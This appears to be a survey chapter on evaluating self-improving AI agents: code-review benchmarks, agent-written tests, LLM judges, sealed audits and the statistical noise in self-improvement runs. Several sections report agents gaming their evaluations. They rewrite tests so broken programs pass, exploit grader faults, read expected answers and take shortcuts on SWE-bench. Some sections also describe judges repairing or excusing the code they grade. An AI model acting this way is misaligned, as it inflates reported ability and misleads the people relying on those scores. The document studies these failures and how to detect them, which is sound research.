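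A reviewer that mistakes documentation for quality can still do damage, because it would tend to favor any coder that writes longer explanations. A coder that learns from its verdicts could raise its scores by adding comments.

### How many real bugs review agents catch

Yang and colleagues built their benchmark, CRBugBench, from the histories of 98 open-source projects. It has 1,000 tasks, each a proposed change that introduced a known bug. Human reviewers caught half of these bugs before the project accepted the change, and people discovered the rest only afterwards. The agent reviews the change without knowing that it contains a bug, and ranks its findings by severity. The table shows how often the known bug was among its first five findings.

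| Reviewer | Caught by people before acceptance | Found later | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | $2.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | $1.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | $0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | $1.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% | $0.24 |

Opus 5 caught 71.9% of the bugs overall, while Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, caught 47.7%. It is especially encouraging that Opus 5 caught 64.2% of the bugs that human reviewers had missed. Yang and colleagues calculate that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of all the bugs. People account for 50 percentage points of that figure because the benchmark was built so that human reviewers had caught half of the bugs.

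The benchmark measures how many known bugs an agent finds, but not how many of its other comments are wrong. Opus 5 made about six comments per review, so a team using it would also need to know how many were worth reading. Haiku's false alarms in the Django experiment show that a team can't assume they all are.

Agents' detection rates were up to 25.5% lower on 800 further tasks from two large private code collections at a company. Only 22.8% of these bugs were visible in the changed lines themselves, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, which explains about a fifth of the difference. The models may also have learned about some of the open-source projects, and even some later fixes, in training.

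Asking GPT-5.6 Sol for a comprehensive list of findings raised its detection rate by about 5 points at no extra cost. Merging five separate reviews worked equally well but cost more than five times as much. Opus 5 gained almost nothing from the same prompt, probably because it reports more findings by default.

Most failures came from misunderstanding the code after finding it. Across six leading models, agents opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of reviews and commented on that file in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. Some agents accepted the author's account too readily. In one change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, a condition did not do what a code comment and the change description said it was meant to do, but every model approved it.

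Running the code could expose errors like this, but agents ran it in only about 8% of their steps. Opus 5 ran code somewhat more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and this sometimes helped. While reviewing a change to GitExtensions, a program for managing code, Opus 5 installed the development tools it needed, wrote a small test of the build process, and showed that a required file was missing from the finished program.

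## Agents that judge their own edits: self-written tests and LLM judges

A reviewer's mistakes do more damage in a self-improvement loop because later edits build on the ones it accepts. The risk is greatest when the agent writes its own reviewer. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, letting agents rewrite both a game-playing program and the tests used to grade it.

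### Ten rounds with a program and its tests

Each run began with a weak program for playing an Atari video game and an initial set of the agent's own tests. In each of ten rounds, a language model read the program, the tests and their latest results, then submitted new versions of the program and tests. The tests produced a self-score from 0 to 1, usually the share of tests passed.

The experimenters measured each final program's real performance over 30 full games that the agent never saw. They also changed the conditions slightly, for example by making the game sometimes repeat the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The table covers seven models, with one program for each model and game. Nothing protected these programs against bad edits.

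| Game | Random play | Human player | Real scores of the seven programs | Self-scores | Programs below random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 0 to 19.1 | 0.77–1.00 | 1 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | −21.0 to −16.2 | 0.83–1.00 | 6 |
| Space Invaders | 148 | 1,669 | 0 to 310 | 0.86–1.00 | 3 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 0 to 110 | 0.70–1.00 | 3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 180 to 1,572 | 0.81–1.00 | 2 |

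All 35 programs ended with a self-score of at least 0.70, but 15 of them did worse than random play. GPT-5.5 had a perfect self-score on every game, including Seaquest, where its program scored zero, and Pong, where its program lost every point.

The count of 15 slightly overstates the problem because six of those programs played Pong, where random play already loses by almost the maximum. Those six were about as bad as random play, not clearly worse. But five of the other nine scored zero.

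In *Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026), OpenAI's Codex, running on GPT-5.4, wrote a Breakout program and raised its score from 387 to the maximum of 864. The agent played full games, saw the real scores and studied videos of its failures. At 387 points, it noticed that the ball was repeating the same path forever, so it made the paddle hit the ball slightly off-center. The two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to feedback, but Weng's agent could tell from real scores how well its program played, which it could not have learned from a passing test.

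### Never finding a good program, or losing one

An agent can end with a low score in two ways. Some agents never found a program that played well, but their tests passed anyway. Others found one, then edited it until it no longer played well and changed their tests to fit the new version.

In one Breakout run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agent lost a good program. The real score reached 17.6, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and ended at 12.2. The pass rate stayed near 100% throughout, so the agent could not tell from it that one version scored less than half as much as another.

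A better acceptance rule can stop an agent from replacing a good program with a worse one, but the agent still has to find the good program first. In Pong, most models never learned to return the ball reliably, so there were few good programs for such a rule to protect.

Guo and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that weaker models tend to overwrite good strategies while stronger ones are more stable. In a later Breakout comparison, GPT-5.5 lost 9.5 points between its best version and its last, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 5.8 and MiniMax-M2.7 lost 2.3, although MiniMax had very few points to lose.

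### Why stricter tests did not help

One possible remedy is to make the agent write better tests. Guo and colleagues tried two rules for this on Breakout, with six models and three runs each. One rule let the agent change its tests only to make them stricter. The other required a new program to beat a trivial baseline.

With each rule, four of the six models ended with a lower real score than with no rule. The average was 9.1 points with no rule, 7.3 with the ban on weaker tests and 6.1 with the baseline rule. The runs varied so much that these drops may be due to chance, but there is no sign that either rule helped.

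Neither rule compares the new program with the current one under realistic conditions. Suppose a test checks that the paddle moves toward a falling ball. The agent can make the test stricter by adding ten more starting positions, without testing what happens when the game repeats an old action. A trivial baseline is also too easy to beat. A program that scores 8 will beat a motionless paddle, even if the previous version scored 18.

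### A limit on the agent's own evidence

Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on any acceptance rule that relies only on evidence the agent can see. Let α be the share of harmless edits that the rule rejects, and β the share of harmful edits that it accepts. Then

α + β ≥ 1 − d

where *d*, the total variation distance, measures how different the evidence looks for harmless and harmful edits. It is the largest gap between the two groups in the probability of any particular set of results. A distance of 0 means that the evidence looks the same for both groups, and a distance of 1 means that it separates them perfectly.

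We can prove the bound by treating an acceptance rule as a list of results that lead to rejection. Harmless edits produce a result on this list with probability α, and harmful edits with probability 1 − β. By definition, these probabilities can't differ by more than *d*, so 1 − β − α is at most *d*, which rearranges to the bound.

Suppose every harmless edit and 80% of harmful edits pass all the agent's tests. The distance is then 0.2, and the two error rates must add up to at least 0.8. A rule that accepts every edit that passes never rejects a harmless edit but keeps 80% of the harmful ones. A stricter rule that keeps only 40% of the harmful edits must reject at least 40% of the harmless ones. No rule based on the same evidence can push both rates below 40%.

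Good self-written tests would make *d* large, so this isn't an argument against such tests in general. The size of *d* for a real agent has to be measured. The bound also applies to outside evidence, so a hidden test helps only if harmful edits tend to do worse on it.

### The sealed acceptance rule

The remedy that Guo and colleagues propose is the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop (SEAL). It adds an audit, a fixed set of hidden games that the agent can neither write nor see. The audit is ordinary scoring code, with no language model involved. One round goes as follows:

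1. The agent submits a new program and new tests.
2. The system checks that the submission is valid and rejects it if not.
3. The system runs the agent's tests and records the self-score, which has no effect on the decision.
4. The audit scores the current program (*b*) and the new one (*c*).
5. The system accepts the new program and tests if *c* ≥ *b* − δ. Otherwise it keeps both the old program and the old tests.
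6. The agent learns only whether the system accepted its submission.

The allowance δ is the larger of a fixed minimum and a set percentage of the current score. It keeps the system from rejecting good programs over small, random drops in score. For example, if the allowance is 10% and the current program scores 20, its replacement must score at least 18.

Small losses can accumulate under such an allowance because each comparison is with the current program rather than the best one so far. Five accepted losses of 10% each would leave 59% of the original score.

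A rule can also require an improvement instead of tolerating a loss. *TAME* (2026) tested this with a language model that edits prompts. When any improvement on the selection tasks was enough for an edit to be accepted, 54 of the 120 accepted edits brought no gain on the test tasks, and in 7 of 10 runs the test score fell by more than 0.02 at some point. No run had such a fall when edits had to improve the selection score by a margin. Requiring a margin of one standard error cut the number of accepted edits by two thirds, yet the total gain was about the same (0.034 compared with 0.037).

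*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that works on itself overnight and must confirm each edit on reserved tasks, which it hasn't used to develop the edit. On most nights, the agent saw an improvement in its own tests but couldn't confirm it on the reserved tasks, so it withdrew the edit. On the one night it kept an edit, five separate tests had clearly favored the change.

### How much the sealed audit adds

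In the main Breakout experiment, the average final score across six models was 21.5 with SEAL and 9.1 without protection, and every model did better with SEAL. But the experiment didn't limit each condition to the same number of proposals, so extra attempts could explain part of the gain. Guo and colleagues therefore ran a smaller comparison with the same number of proposals in each condition.

| Model | No protection | Self-test gate | SEAL |
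|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 12.2 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 9.9 | 17.6 | 20.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.5 | 19.9 | 22.0 |
| **Average** | **7.7** | **13.9** | **15.4** |

The self-test gate accepts or rejects edits using the agent's own tests, and it keeps the old program and tests after a rejection. In the smaller comparison, it accounts for 6.2 of SEAL's 7.7-point gain, so most of the gain came without any hidden audit. This is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where the same gate didn't help. It averaged 9.6 points across the five models with results, compared with 9.8 without protection and 21.6 with SEAL. The smaller comparison can't show which result is right.

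The self-test gate and SEAL both helped by keeping good programs from being overwritten, but neither led to much better ones. The best version found during a run averaged between 14 and 16 points in all three conditions. By the last round, agents without protection had lost an average of 6.9 points from that best version, compared with 0.5 with the self-test gate and 0.4 with SEAL.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether hiding the audit's scores matters, by running a version of the main experiment in which the agent saw them after a rejection. Five of the six models did worse than with hidden scores, and one did equally well. The average fell from 21.5 to 15.4, though much of the drop comes from one model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, whose three runs with SEAL varied widely. An agent that sees the scores can tune its program to the audit, which makes the audit a weaker test of how the program will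 do in other games. An audit with visible scores was still better than no protection for five of the six models.

The hidden audit can be wrong too. In one run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SEAL replaced a program because the new one raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2, even though the real score fell from 17.6 to 13.8. SEAL then rejected all 19 later proposals, whose audit scores were between 5.7 and 8.0. Those rejections were probably right, but SEAL had already discarded the better program, which an archive like the Darwin Gödel Machine's would have kept.

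On three other games, SEAL raised the final score in 9 of 12 comparisons and lowered it slightly in one. The gains varied widely. In Ms. Pac-Man, DeepSeek's score rose from 204 to 1,092, while GPT-5.5's rose from 779 to 801. Both ties were in Pong, and in each the program lost every point with or without the audit.

### How far the games stand in for software

The finding that 15 of 35 programs written by the Atari agents did worse than random play is weak evidence of how often self-written tests would mislead an agent on a software project. The Atari agents had to discover what good play required, whereas a coding agent usually has a bug report or a specification, and often a test suite that other people wrote. SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine also chose their self-edits by benchmark scores, not by tests they wrote themselves.

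Software tests sometimes repeat the mistakes of the program they check. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs from five models, choosing bugs that were fairly hard to expose. Tests caught about 14% of the bugs when a model wrote them in the same conversation as the faulty code, and 25% when it saw only the task description.

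Writing more tests didn't solve the problem. When instructed to question and revise its tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote nearly twice as many, but they still caught fewer bugs than tests written from the description alone. Nearly all the test suites ran more than 90% of the program's lines, but the tests often triggered the faulty behavior and then checked for the wrong result. Reflexion's loop had the same weakness when wrong programs passed its self-written tests.

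This suggests writing the tests before the code or in a fresh session. The Atari agents instead revised their tests with the program in view. But even independent tests miss many faults. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that corrected test suites caught at most about 30% of the faults in model-written code, even with inputs that triggered the faults and an explicit description of the right behavior.

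Cao, Deng and Kersting (*Blind to What They Can Fix*, 2026) studied a related kind of self-written check. Their agents improved a program that then ran unsupervised and was supposed to raise an alarm if something went wrong. One program added and removed servers as demand changed, and another compiled a daily report from several simulated apps. The experimenters then changed the environment until the program failed, for example by altering what an app's reply meant.

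The checks that Codex wrote missed 64% of the failures in the server task and 89% in the report task. When Codex was called back, it repaired every failure in these two tasks that its program had not flagged.

Codex's checks caught far more failures when it was told what the checks were for. In a fresh set of programs for the report task, the checks missed 95% of failures under the standard instructions. They missed none when the instructions explained that only a failed check would call the agent back. Checks from three open models still missed between 84% and 100% of failures with the same explanation.

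These checks monitor a running program and aren't used to decide whether to keep an edit. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that the Atari experiment proves agents can't write useful tests. Guo and colleagues tried formal restrictions on the tests, but a capable agent may write much better tests if it understands what depends on them.

### A catalog of judge failures

Many tasks have no simple score, so developers use a language model as the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes how such judges failed over several months of real use, in loops where one model repeatedly rewrote a prompt and the system kept the versions that scored best. Nine of the ten task sets involved legal and commercial documents, and the tenth involved rating code quality. Wahi sorts the failures into four classes and counts eleven kinds, although the catalog lists twelve.

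| Class | Where the score goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Judge bias | The model's judgment | A service that leaked memory until it crashed got 4 out of 5 for robustness from the judge and 1 from a human expert |
| Harness and metric failures | The software that collects and calculates scores | The scoring program crashed on correct answers because they arrived in a different format |
| Ground-truth errors | The reference answers | The agent lost points for correctly noticing that a contract lacked required tax clauses |
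| Reward hacking | The agent or the model editing it | Explanations full of the judge's preferred terms raised a pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%, with no improvement in finding problems |

These errors do more damage when a loop acts on them. After the judge penalized the correct finding about tax clauses, the model editing the prompt deleted the tax rules, and the score improved even though the agent got worse.

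In another case, an edit replaced a code judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained ratings, so the scoring program filled in 3 out of 5 for everything. Human ratings were closer to 3 on average than to the judge's usual 4s and 5s, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points and the system chose the placeholder. A person later noticed the mistake.

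The largest gap between reported and real ability came from reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the task better. On 47 contract tasks, agents scored 100% because they had access to the expected answers. When Wahi removed that access, the same system scored 68.1%. Agents also had perfect scores on five other task sets, where their real pass rates were between 35.3% and 88.9%.

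The perfect scores revealed the problem. One contract task accidentally had an absurd reference answer that no honest analysis would produce, so an agent that passed it must have seen the answer. Wahi now includes impossible tasks on purpose, and a perfect score triggers an investigation.

Rewriting the judge's instructions didn't clearly make it more accurate. Over the first five rounds, exact agreement with reference ratings on 54 code directories fell from 46.3% to 42.6%. In the sixth round, the judge had to explain its rating before giving it, and agreement rose to 51.9%. Wahi treats this as evidence that constraints on the output work better than advice. But the final judge agreed on only three more directories than the original one, and that difference could easily be chance. Also, a model supplied the reference ratings for 39 of the 54 directories.

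Wahi's current system still uses an LLM reviewer, but gives it less authority. Simple mechanical checks come first, and the reviewer can't overrule them. If an edit passes both, the system applies it, reruns the tasks and restores the old prompt if the pass rate falls. In about fifty rounds, these safeguards were triggered 13 times. In six of those cases, the reviewer had approved an edit that then lowered the pass rate, once from 88.9% to 33.3%.

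Those six cases are the strongest evidence in the report for testing an edit instead of only reading it. The rule is still fairly loose, because an edit stays if the pass rate doesn't fall, and most of the task sets have fewer than 20 tasks. Many useless edits could get through, as they did in the *TAME* runs without a margin. Testing also accounts for most of the cost. In one run, the models used about 15,000 tokens to diagnose, write and review an edit, and about 45 million to run the tasks.

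All the models came from one family, and Wahi recorded the failures while doing other work. The catalog is therefore a useful list of failures to check for, but it can't show how common each one is.

### Judges that repair or excuse the code

A judge that can run code has more evidence, but it can also interfere with what it is judging. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes an agent that judged whole software projects that other models had written from a description. The judge turned the description into a checklist, inspected the code and gave an overall score. To test the judge, the team compared its scores with the results of the original projects' test suites on 104 tasks, with up to four candidate projects for each.

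Early versions of the judge often read the code without running it. When told to run tests, the judge mostly tested individual functions, so a project that couldn't load its own files might still score well.

The judge also sometimes took on the coder's role by fixing bugs before it scored the project, so its score applied to the repaired code. At other times it relied on tests the coder had left in the project, or excused a failed test by arguing that the project's different behavior was acceptable. Anthropic's evaluator similarly dismissed real bugs as minor.

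The team revised the judge's instructions step by step and measured how often it picked the project that passed the most tests.

| Main change to the instructions | Best project chosen |
|---|---|
| Run tests | 57.9% |
| Test the whole project | 63.9% |
| Don't repair or excuse the code | 62.4% |
| Read only the code that matters | 67.4% |
| Add many more detailed rules | 59.6% |

The ban on repairs and excuses made little difference to this measure, although the judge's ranking of all the candidates improved slightly. The team concludes that too many rules overwhelm the judge. That is plausible, but the drop from 67.4% to 59.6% represents only about eight tasks, and one model's score varied by around 10 points between runs with identical instructions.

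With the fourth set of instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 picked the best project 70.4% of the time, compared with 54.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Averaged over all tasks, Opus's choice passed 5.2 percentage points fewer tests than the best project, or roughly 18 points fewer for each wrong choice.

Opus was also unreliable at deciding whether a project was good enough. The projects it rated as passing overall passed only 61.5% of the original tests on average. Some of those tests probably check details that the description left open, so this figure may understate the projects' quality. But a loop that accepted every project with a passing rating would keep a lot of unfinished work.

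Real tests can also mislead when a model learns to exploit them. The Qwen Team trained a model on software repairs with test results as the reward. Across three versions of SWE-bench, 28.6% of its attempts passed the tests through a shortcut, such as finding an existing solution instead of working one out. After the team added a monitor that penalized suspicious behavior during training, successful shortcuts fell to 0.6%, and repairs without a detected shortcut rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The team used the same monitor to count shortcuts, so any it couldn't recognize would be counted as legitimate repairs. The experiment changed the model's weights rather than its scaffold, but a loop that selects self-edits by test score also rewards edits that exploit the tests.

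### A fixed judge and a changing agent

Even a judge that nobody tampers with can become less accurate as the agent improves. Suppose an old agent and a new one each solve half their tasks, and the judge accepts 90% of correct patches from both. It accepts 20% of the old agent's wrong patches but 30% of the new agent's, because the new agent's wrong patches look more convincing. The judged score then rises from 55% to 60%, even though the new agent solves no more tasks than the old one.

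Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, looked for this effect in 35 sets of published patches for 250 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The patches all came from the same simple scaffold, mostly with different models. Three LLM judges read them without seeing the test results. The judges accepted more of the failed patches from stronger agents than from weaker ones, even on the same tasks. A follow-up with eight versions of another agent, OpenHands, found the same pattern.

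This matters most when two versions are close, as successive self-edits usually are. Li compared 20 pairs of versions with each of the three judges. In 8 of the 60 comparisons, the judge's verdicts indicated a clear improvement that the test results couldn't confirm. Some patches counted as failures may have been correct but failed overly strict tests. Nobody has checked them by hand yet.

Correcting for a judge's errors doesn't solve the problem if the error rates were measured on an earlier version of the agent. When Li measured a judge's error rates on the old version and used those rates to correct the new version's score, the average error in the comparison grew from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The Red Queen Gödel Machine's fixed set of known answers could go out of date in the same way, because it tests reviewers on old examples rather than on the newest agent's work.

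Li recommends checking both versions' current outputs against real test results on the same tasks. With 80 tested tasks, adding the judge's verdicts to this check narrowed the uncertainty in the comparison by only about 5%.

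## A replication study of 1,030 self-improvement runs

Real test results avoid a judge's biases, but they still vary from run to run. Most developers run their search only once or a few times, so a good result may be largely due to luck. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters with 1,030 complete runs of seven published methods. They conclude that self-improvement often stalls because scores are too noisy to show which edits help, not because models fail to write helpful ones. They use "resolution" to mean the smallest true improvement that an evaluation can reliably distinguish from noise.

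### The methods and the repeated runs

All seven methods keep the model's weights fixed. Four change text that the agent reads, and the other three change the scaffold more broadly.

| Method | What it changes | How it chooses edits |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA | A prompt | A new prompt must beat its parent on three training tasks |
| SkillOpt-Lite | A skill document | The edit must raise the validation score |
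| Trace2Skill | A skill document | It merges all edits |
| ReasoningBank | A memory bank | It keeps every lesson |
| HarnessLens | Instructions, skills and tool descriptions | The edit must pass a check on a few training tasks, then a validation test |
| Meta-Harness | Scaffold code | It takes the highest training score among five versions |
| AHE | The agent's whole workspace | It takes the highest validation score among five versions |

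In each run, one model solves the tasks, works out why attempts failed and writes the edits. The benchmark score is used in place of a reviewer. A validation score is based on a single attempt at each task.

The four main benchmarks are ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation), SpreadsheetBench (changes to spreadsheets), OfficeQA (questions about US Treasury reports) and Terminal-Bench 2.1. On Terminal-Bench, the agents learned from 18 tasks, used another 18 for validation and took the final test on the remaining 53.

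The six models ranged from the small GPT-5.4 nano to Kimi-K3, but the team could afford to run only three of them on Terminal-Bench. It ran each method at least eight times on every pairing of model and benchmark in that method's part of the study, and evaluated each finished agent on the held-out test 8 or 16 times.

### Two sources of variation

Suppose two runs of the same method produce agents whose true success rates are 60% and 64%. The difference comes from the search, which took a different path each time. A score from one run and one test includes both this difference and evaluation noise:

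variance of a single score = τ² + σ²

τ is the standard deviation of true quality between runs, and σ is the standard deviation between repeated tests of the same agent. Zeng and colleagues found that σ ranged from 1.0 to 4.5 percentage points and was highest on Terminal-Bench, while τ ranged from 0 to 12.3 points. They made 341 comparisons of average scores, either between two methods or between a method and the unmodified agent. In 217 of them, the difference was smaller than one standard deviation of a single-run comparison.

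Testing an unchanged agent twice is a simple way to see evaluation noise. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested an untrained model twice on 200 math problems, using a setting that should make its answers repeatable. The model still appeared to learn six problems and forget nine between the tests. The study is about training a model's weights, but the same control would work for scaffolds.

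### Why a 3.4-point lead needs 23 runs

Zeng and colleagues collected 171 results from nine papers to find out how large the differences between methods usually are. The new method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points, and the middle half of the leads fell between 1.2 and 6.6 points. None of the results included an error estimate, and only six were averages over more than one run of the search.

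The number of runs each method needs is

N ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) / Δ)² × (τ² + σ²)

where Δ is the true difference between the two methods. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A single score on Terminal-Bench typically has a standard deviation of about 4.1 points, so a 3.4-point lead requires

N ≥ 2 × (2.80 / 3.4)² × 4.1² ≈ 23

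runs per method. One Terminal-Bench run uses about 43 million tokens, so 23 runs would take roughly a billion tokens for each method and model, before the final tests.

| Benchmark | Runs for a 1.2-point lead | Runs for a 3.4-point lead | Runs for a 6.6-point lead | 3.4-point lead, with many tests of each agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 33 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| OfficeQA | 75 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
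| ALFWorld | 152 | 19 | 6 | 9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 181 | 23 | 6 | 3 |

The last column shows why it helps to know σ and τ separately. On Terminal-Bench, most of the variation is evaluation noise, so testing each finished agent many times reduces the number of searches needed from 23 to about three. On ALFWorld, results differ more between searches, so nine would still be needed even with unlimited testing.

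If each of the four text methods is run once and tested once, the true best method ranks first on Terminal-Bench 33% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess. On the other three benchmarks, it ranks first between 51% and 73% of the time.

The reruns also tested ReasoningBank independently. On SpreadsheetBench, the agent's average score with ReasoningBank stayed within 1.5 points of its score without memory for all six models. On Terminal-Bench, ReasoningBank changed the score by −0.5, +2.3 and −1.0 points with the three models. The study didn't include SWE-bench Verified, where ReasoningBank's developers reported gains of 3 to 5 points, so its results don't directly contradict theirs.

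### Large gains from one added sentence

Some benchmarks showed gains of 10 to 40 points, far too large to be noise. Zeng and colleagues audited the largest gains on twelve benchmarks with three models. For each gain, they read the evolved prompts and skills, picked the instruction that seemed most responsible, and added only that instruction to the original agent.

In the 27 cases where the reported gain was above 3 points and this test was possible, the single instruction recovered a median of 90% of the gain. It usually exploited a fault in the scoring. For example, the SpreadsheetBench grader released with one of the methods read every formula as an empty cell, so an agent could gain about 30 points by writing computed values instead.

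The team then repaired the evaluations and scored the same agents again, and the median gain fell from 17.6 to 0.8 points. The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Benchmark | Original agent | Evolved agent | Original plus one instruction | Original, repaired scoring | Evolved, repaired scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 35.3% | 73.7% | 75.2% | 69.4% | 75.3% |
| OfficeQA | 35.5% | 56.6% | 56.9% | 61.0% | 60.9% |
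| AIME 2025 | 11.5% | 51.0% | 69.3% | 80.3% | 82.8% |
| LiveMathematicianBench | 37.0% | 73.8% | 46.7% | 60.8% | 59.6% |
| HotpotQA | 51.2% | 57.9% | 63.8% | 83.8% | 89.2% |

On LiveMathematicianBench, some multiple-choice questions included an option stating that a stronger result could be proved, and that option was correct all 85 times it appeared. Luna learned to choose that option from the evolved skill. The single instruction worked less well because Luna often didn't follow it.

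The team chose each instruction after reading the evolved text, so the audit shows that one sentence was enough for most of these gains, but it doesn't show that the rest of the text was useless. On HotpotQA, which requires information from several articles, GEPA also made the agents better at finding the right articles, and a gain of 5 to 8 points remained after the repair.

The largest legitimate gains came from changes to the scaffold. AHE and Meta-Harness raised ALFWorld scores by 16 to 32 points with two of the models, because the starting agent was shown only the last two steps of its history. One run gained 29 points by changing only that setting. SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) similarly gained from fixing their crude file editors. In each case, the flaw affected many tasks, so fixing it produced a gain large enough to detect even with a noisy test.

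On SpreadsheetBench, fewer runs learned to write values when doing so raised the score less. With the faulty grader, all eight runs of SkillOpt-Lite with GPT-5.4 nano learned to write values. With the repaired grader, writing values was still worth about 6 points, because the grader couldn't calculate some formulas. But 6 points is only two or three of the 39 validation tasks, and 2 of 12 new runs ended with agents that wrote values.

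### Useful edits in the candidate pool

To study how edits are written separately from how they are chosen, Zeng and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write 100 skill documents based on attempts at ten Terminal-Bench tasks. They tested every skill 16 times on each of ten other tasks, making 16,000 attempts.

With a two-hour limit per attempt, the average skill scored 49.2% and the best scored 57.5%. An average over 160 attempts has a standard error of up to 4 points, so even if 100 skills were equally good, the best score could be 8 points above the average by luck.

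In a second calculation, the team estimated a success rate of 61.8% if the best skill is chosen separately for each task. To account for luck, they repeated the calculation with 100 simulated skills that were all equally good, and got 58.4%. They take the difference of 3.4 points as evidence that some skills really are better than others for particular tasks. The difference ranged from 2.2 to 6.4 points under other statistical assumptions, and the smallest value was not clearly above zero.

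In a second pool of 100 skills, tested on 11 tasks, about 30% made the agent perform worse than it did with no skill. The two best raised its average by 11.4 points, though luck and selection inflate that figure too. Both told the agent to use the exact function and class names given in the task, which is sensible because hidden tests look for those names. Material from six of the 11 tasks was also used to write the skills, so the pool may have done better here than it would on new tasks.

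### Choosing between two skills

The study then tested whether common selection methods could find the better skills in this second pool. Each method used one or two attempts per skill, and the remaining attempts were used to measure the skill's true quality. The judge in the judge-based methods was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was given the full record of an attempt but not whether it had passed.

| Selection method | Better of two skills chosen |
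|---|---|
| Test score from one attempt | 49.7% |
| SkillOpt-Lite's rule | 48.6% |
| GEPA's rule | 48.6% |
| LLM judge, one attempt at a time | 45.4% |
| LLM judge, two attempts side by side | 49.0% |
| LLM judge with ACE's reflection instructions | 46.9% |

None of them beat a coin toss. The first judge may even have been slightly worse than one.

This test was harder than selection in most real loops. A real loop adds up results over many tasks, but this test compared skills one task at a time. With a single pass-or-fail attempt, roughly half or more of the pairs therefore tied, and a random choice settled each tie. One fairly cheap model also made all the judgments, and a stronger judge might do better.

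DGM did make progress by choosing edits on test scores, even though He found no sign in its public logs that edits fixed the failures behind them. The size of the edits' effects can explain the difference. If the true quality of the candidates has a standard deviation of *s* and both quality and noise follow normal distributions, the candidate with the higher score is the better one with probability

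1/2 + arcsin(r) / π, where r = s / √(s² + σ²)

He estimated that the real spread between DGM's edits was 6.4 points and the noise was at most 3.3 points. With those values, the higher-scoring of two edits is the better one about 85% of the time. For a Terminal-Bench skill, the noise on 18 validation tasks is about 7 points. If the skills' true quality varies by only 2 points, the higher-scoring of two skills is the better one 59% of the time. DGM's edits were probably easier to judge because they started from a weak scaffold and changed the agent's ability so much.

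### How errors build up over rounds

The clearest evidence about real loops comes from Zeng and colleagues, who retested every intermediate version from eight runs of SkillOpt-Lite and eight of GEPA with each of two models. They tested each version eight times on each of the 18 validation tasks. Validation scores had risen by 6.9 to 9.0 points during the runs, but in the retests the change ranged from −3.2 to +0.4 points.

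Luck alone would produce a rise of about that size. Suppose the loop scores an original agent and three useless edits, each with 7 points of noise, and keeps the one with the highest score. On average, that score will be about 7 points above the true value.

A lucky score also makes later progress harder. Suppose an agent that really solves 60% of its tasks happens to score 80%. A later edit that raises its true rate to 70% will usually score below 80%, so the loop rejects a large improvement.

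All runs started from the same agent and drifted apart as they accepted different edits. By the last round, the standard deviation in true quality between runs was 2.0 to 4.9 points, depending on the method and model. A spread that large can change which of two methods seems better.

### Repeated validation and process checks

The direct remedy is to test each candidate more times. Zeng and colleagues ran SkillOpt-Lite 16 times, scoring each task by the average of 16 validation attempts instead of a single attempt. The average final test score rose from 61.4% to 64.4%, and the best agent's score rose from 64.8% to 72.7%. With single attempts, a lucky score had typically stopped progress within four rounds.

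This supports the hypothesis, because better selection helped without any change to how the model wrote edits. But the average gain was only 3 points, and validation took 16 times the resources. More accurate scores also made the rule more conservative once it had found a good agent.

Another option is to measure the agent's behavior as well as its success. The team counted how often an agent's checks, such as running a test, revealed a failure to it. This measure's variance was 13 to 57 times smaller than that of the pass-or-fail result. Low variance doesn't necessarily make the measure useful, though, since an agent can run good checks and still fail the task. The team recommends it for diagnosis rather than for selecting edits.

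They also suggest testing the two halves of a method separately, by measuring how good the best of *K* proposed edits is and how much of that quality the selection rule captures from a fixed pool. The fixed-pool experiments all used Terminal-Bench, so similar tests on other benchmarks would show how widely the hypothesis holds.

### Memories that depend on task order

An earlier study, *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, August 2026), found similar problems in methods that don't select edits by score. It tested ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory, which stores step-by-step procedures from successful attempts. The agents used websites rather than writing code, and their memories grew as they worked through each benchmark.

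In 17 of 24 comparisons, results varied more across three identical runs with memory than without it. On 180 tasks involving the code-hosting site GitLab, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. Three runs give only a rough estimate of variation, so the pattern across all 24 comparisons matters more than any single one.

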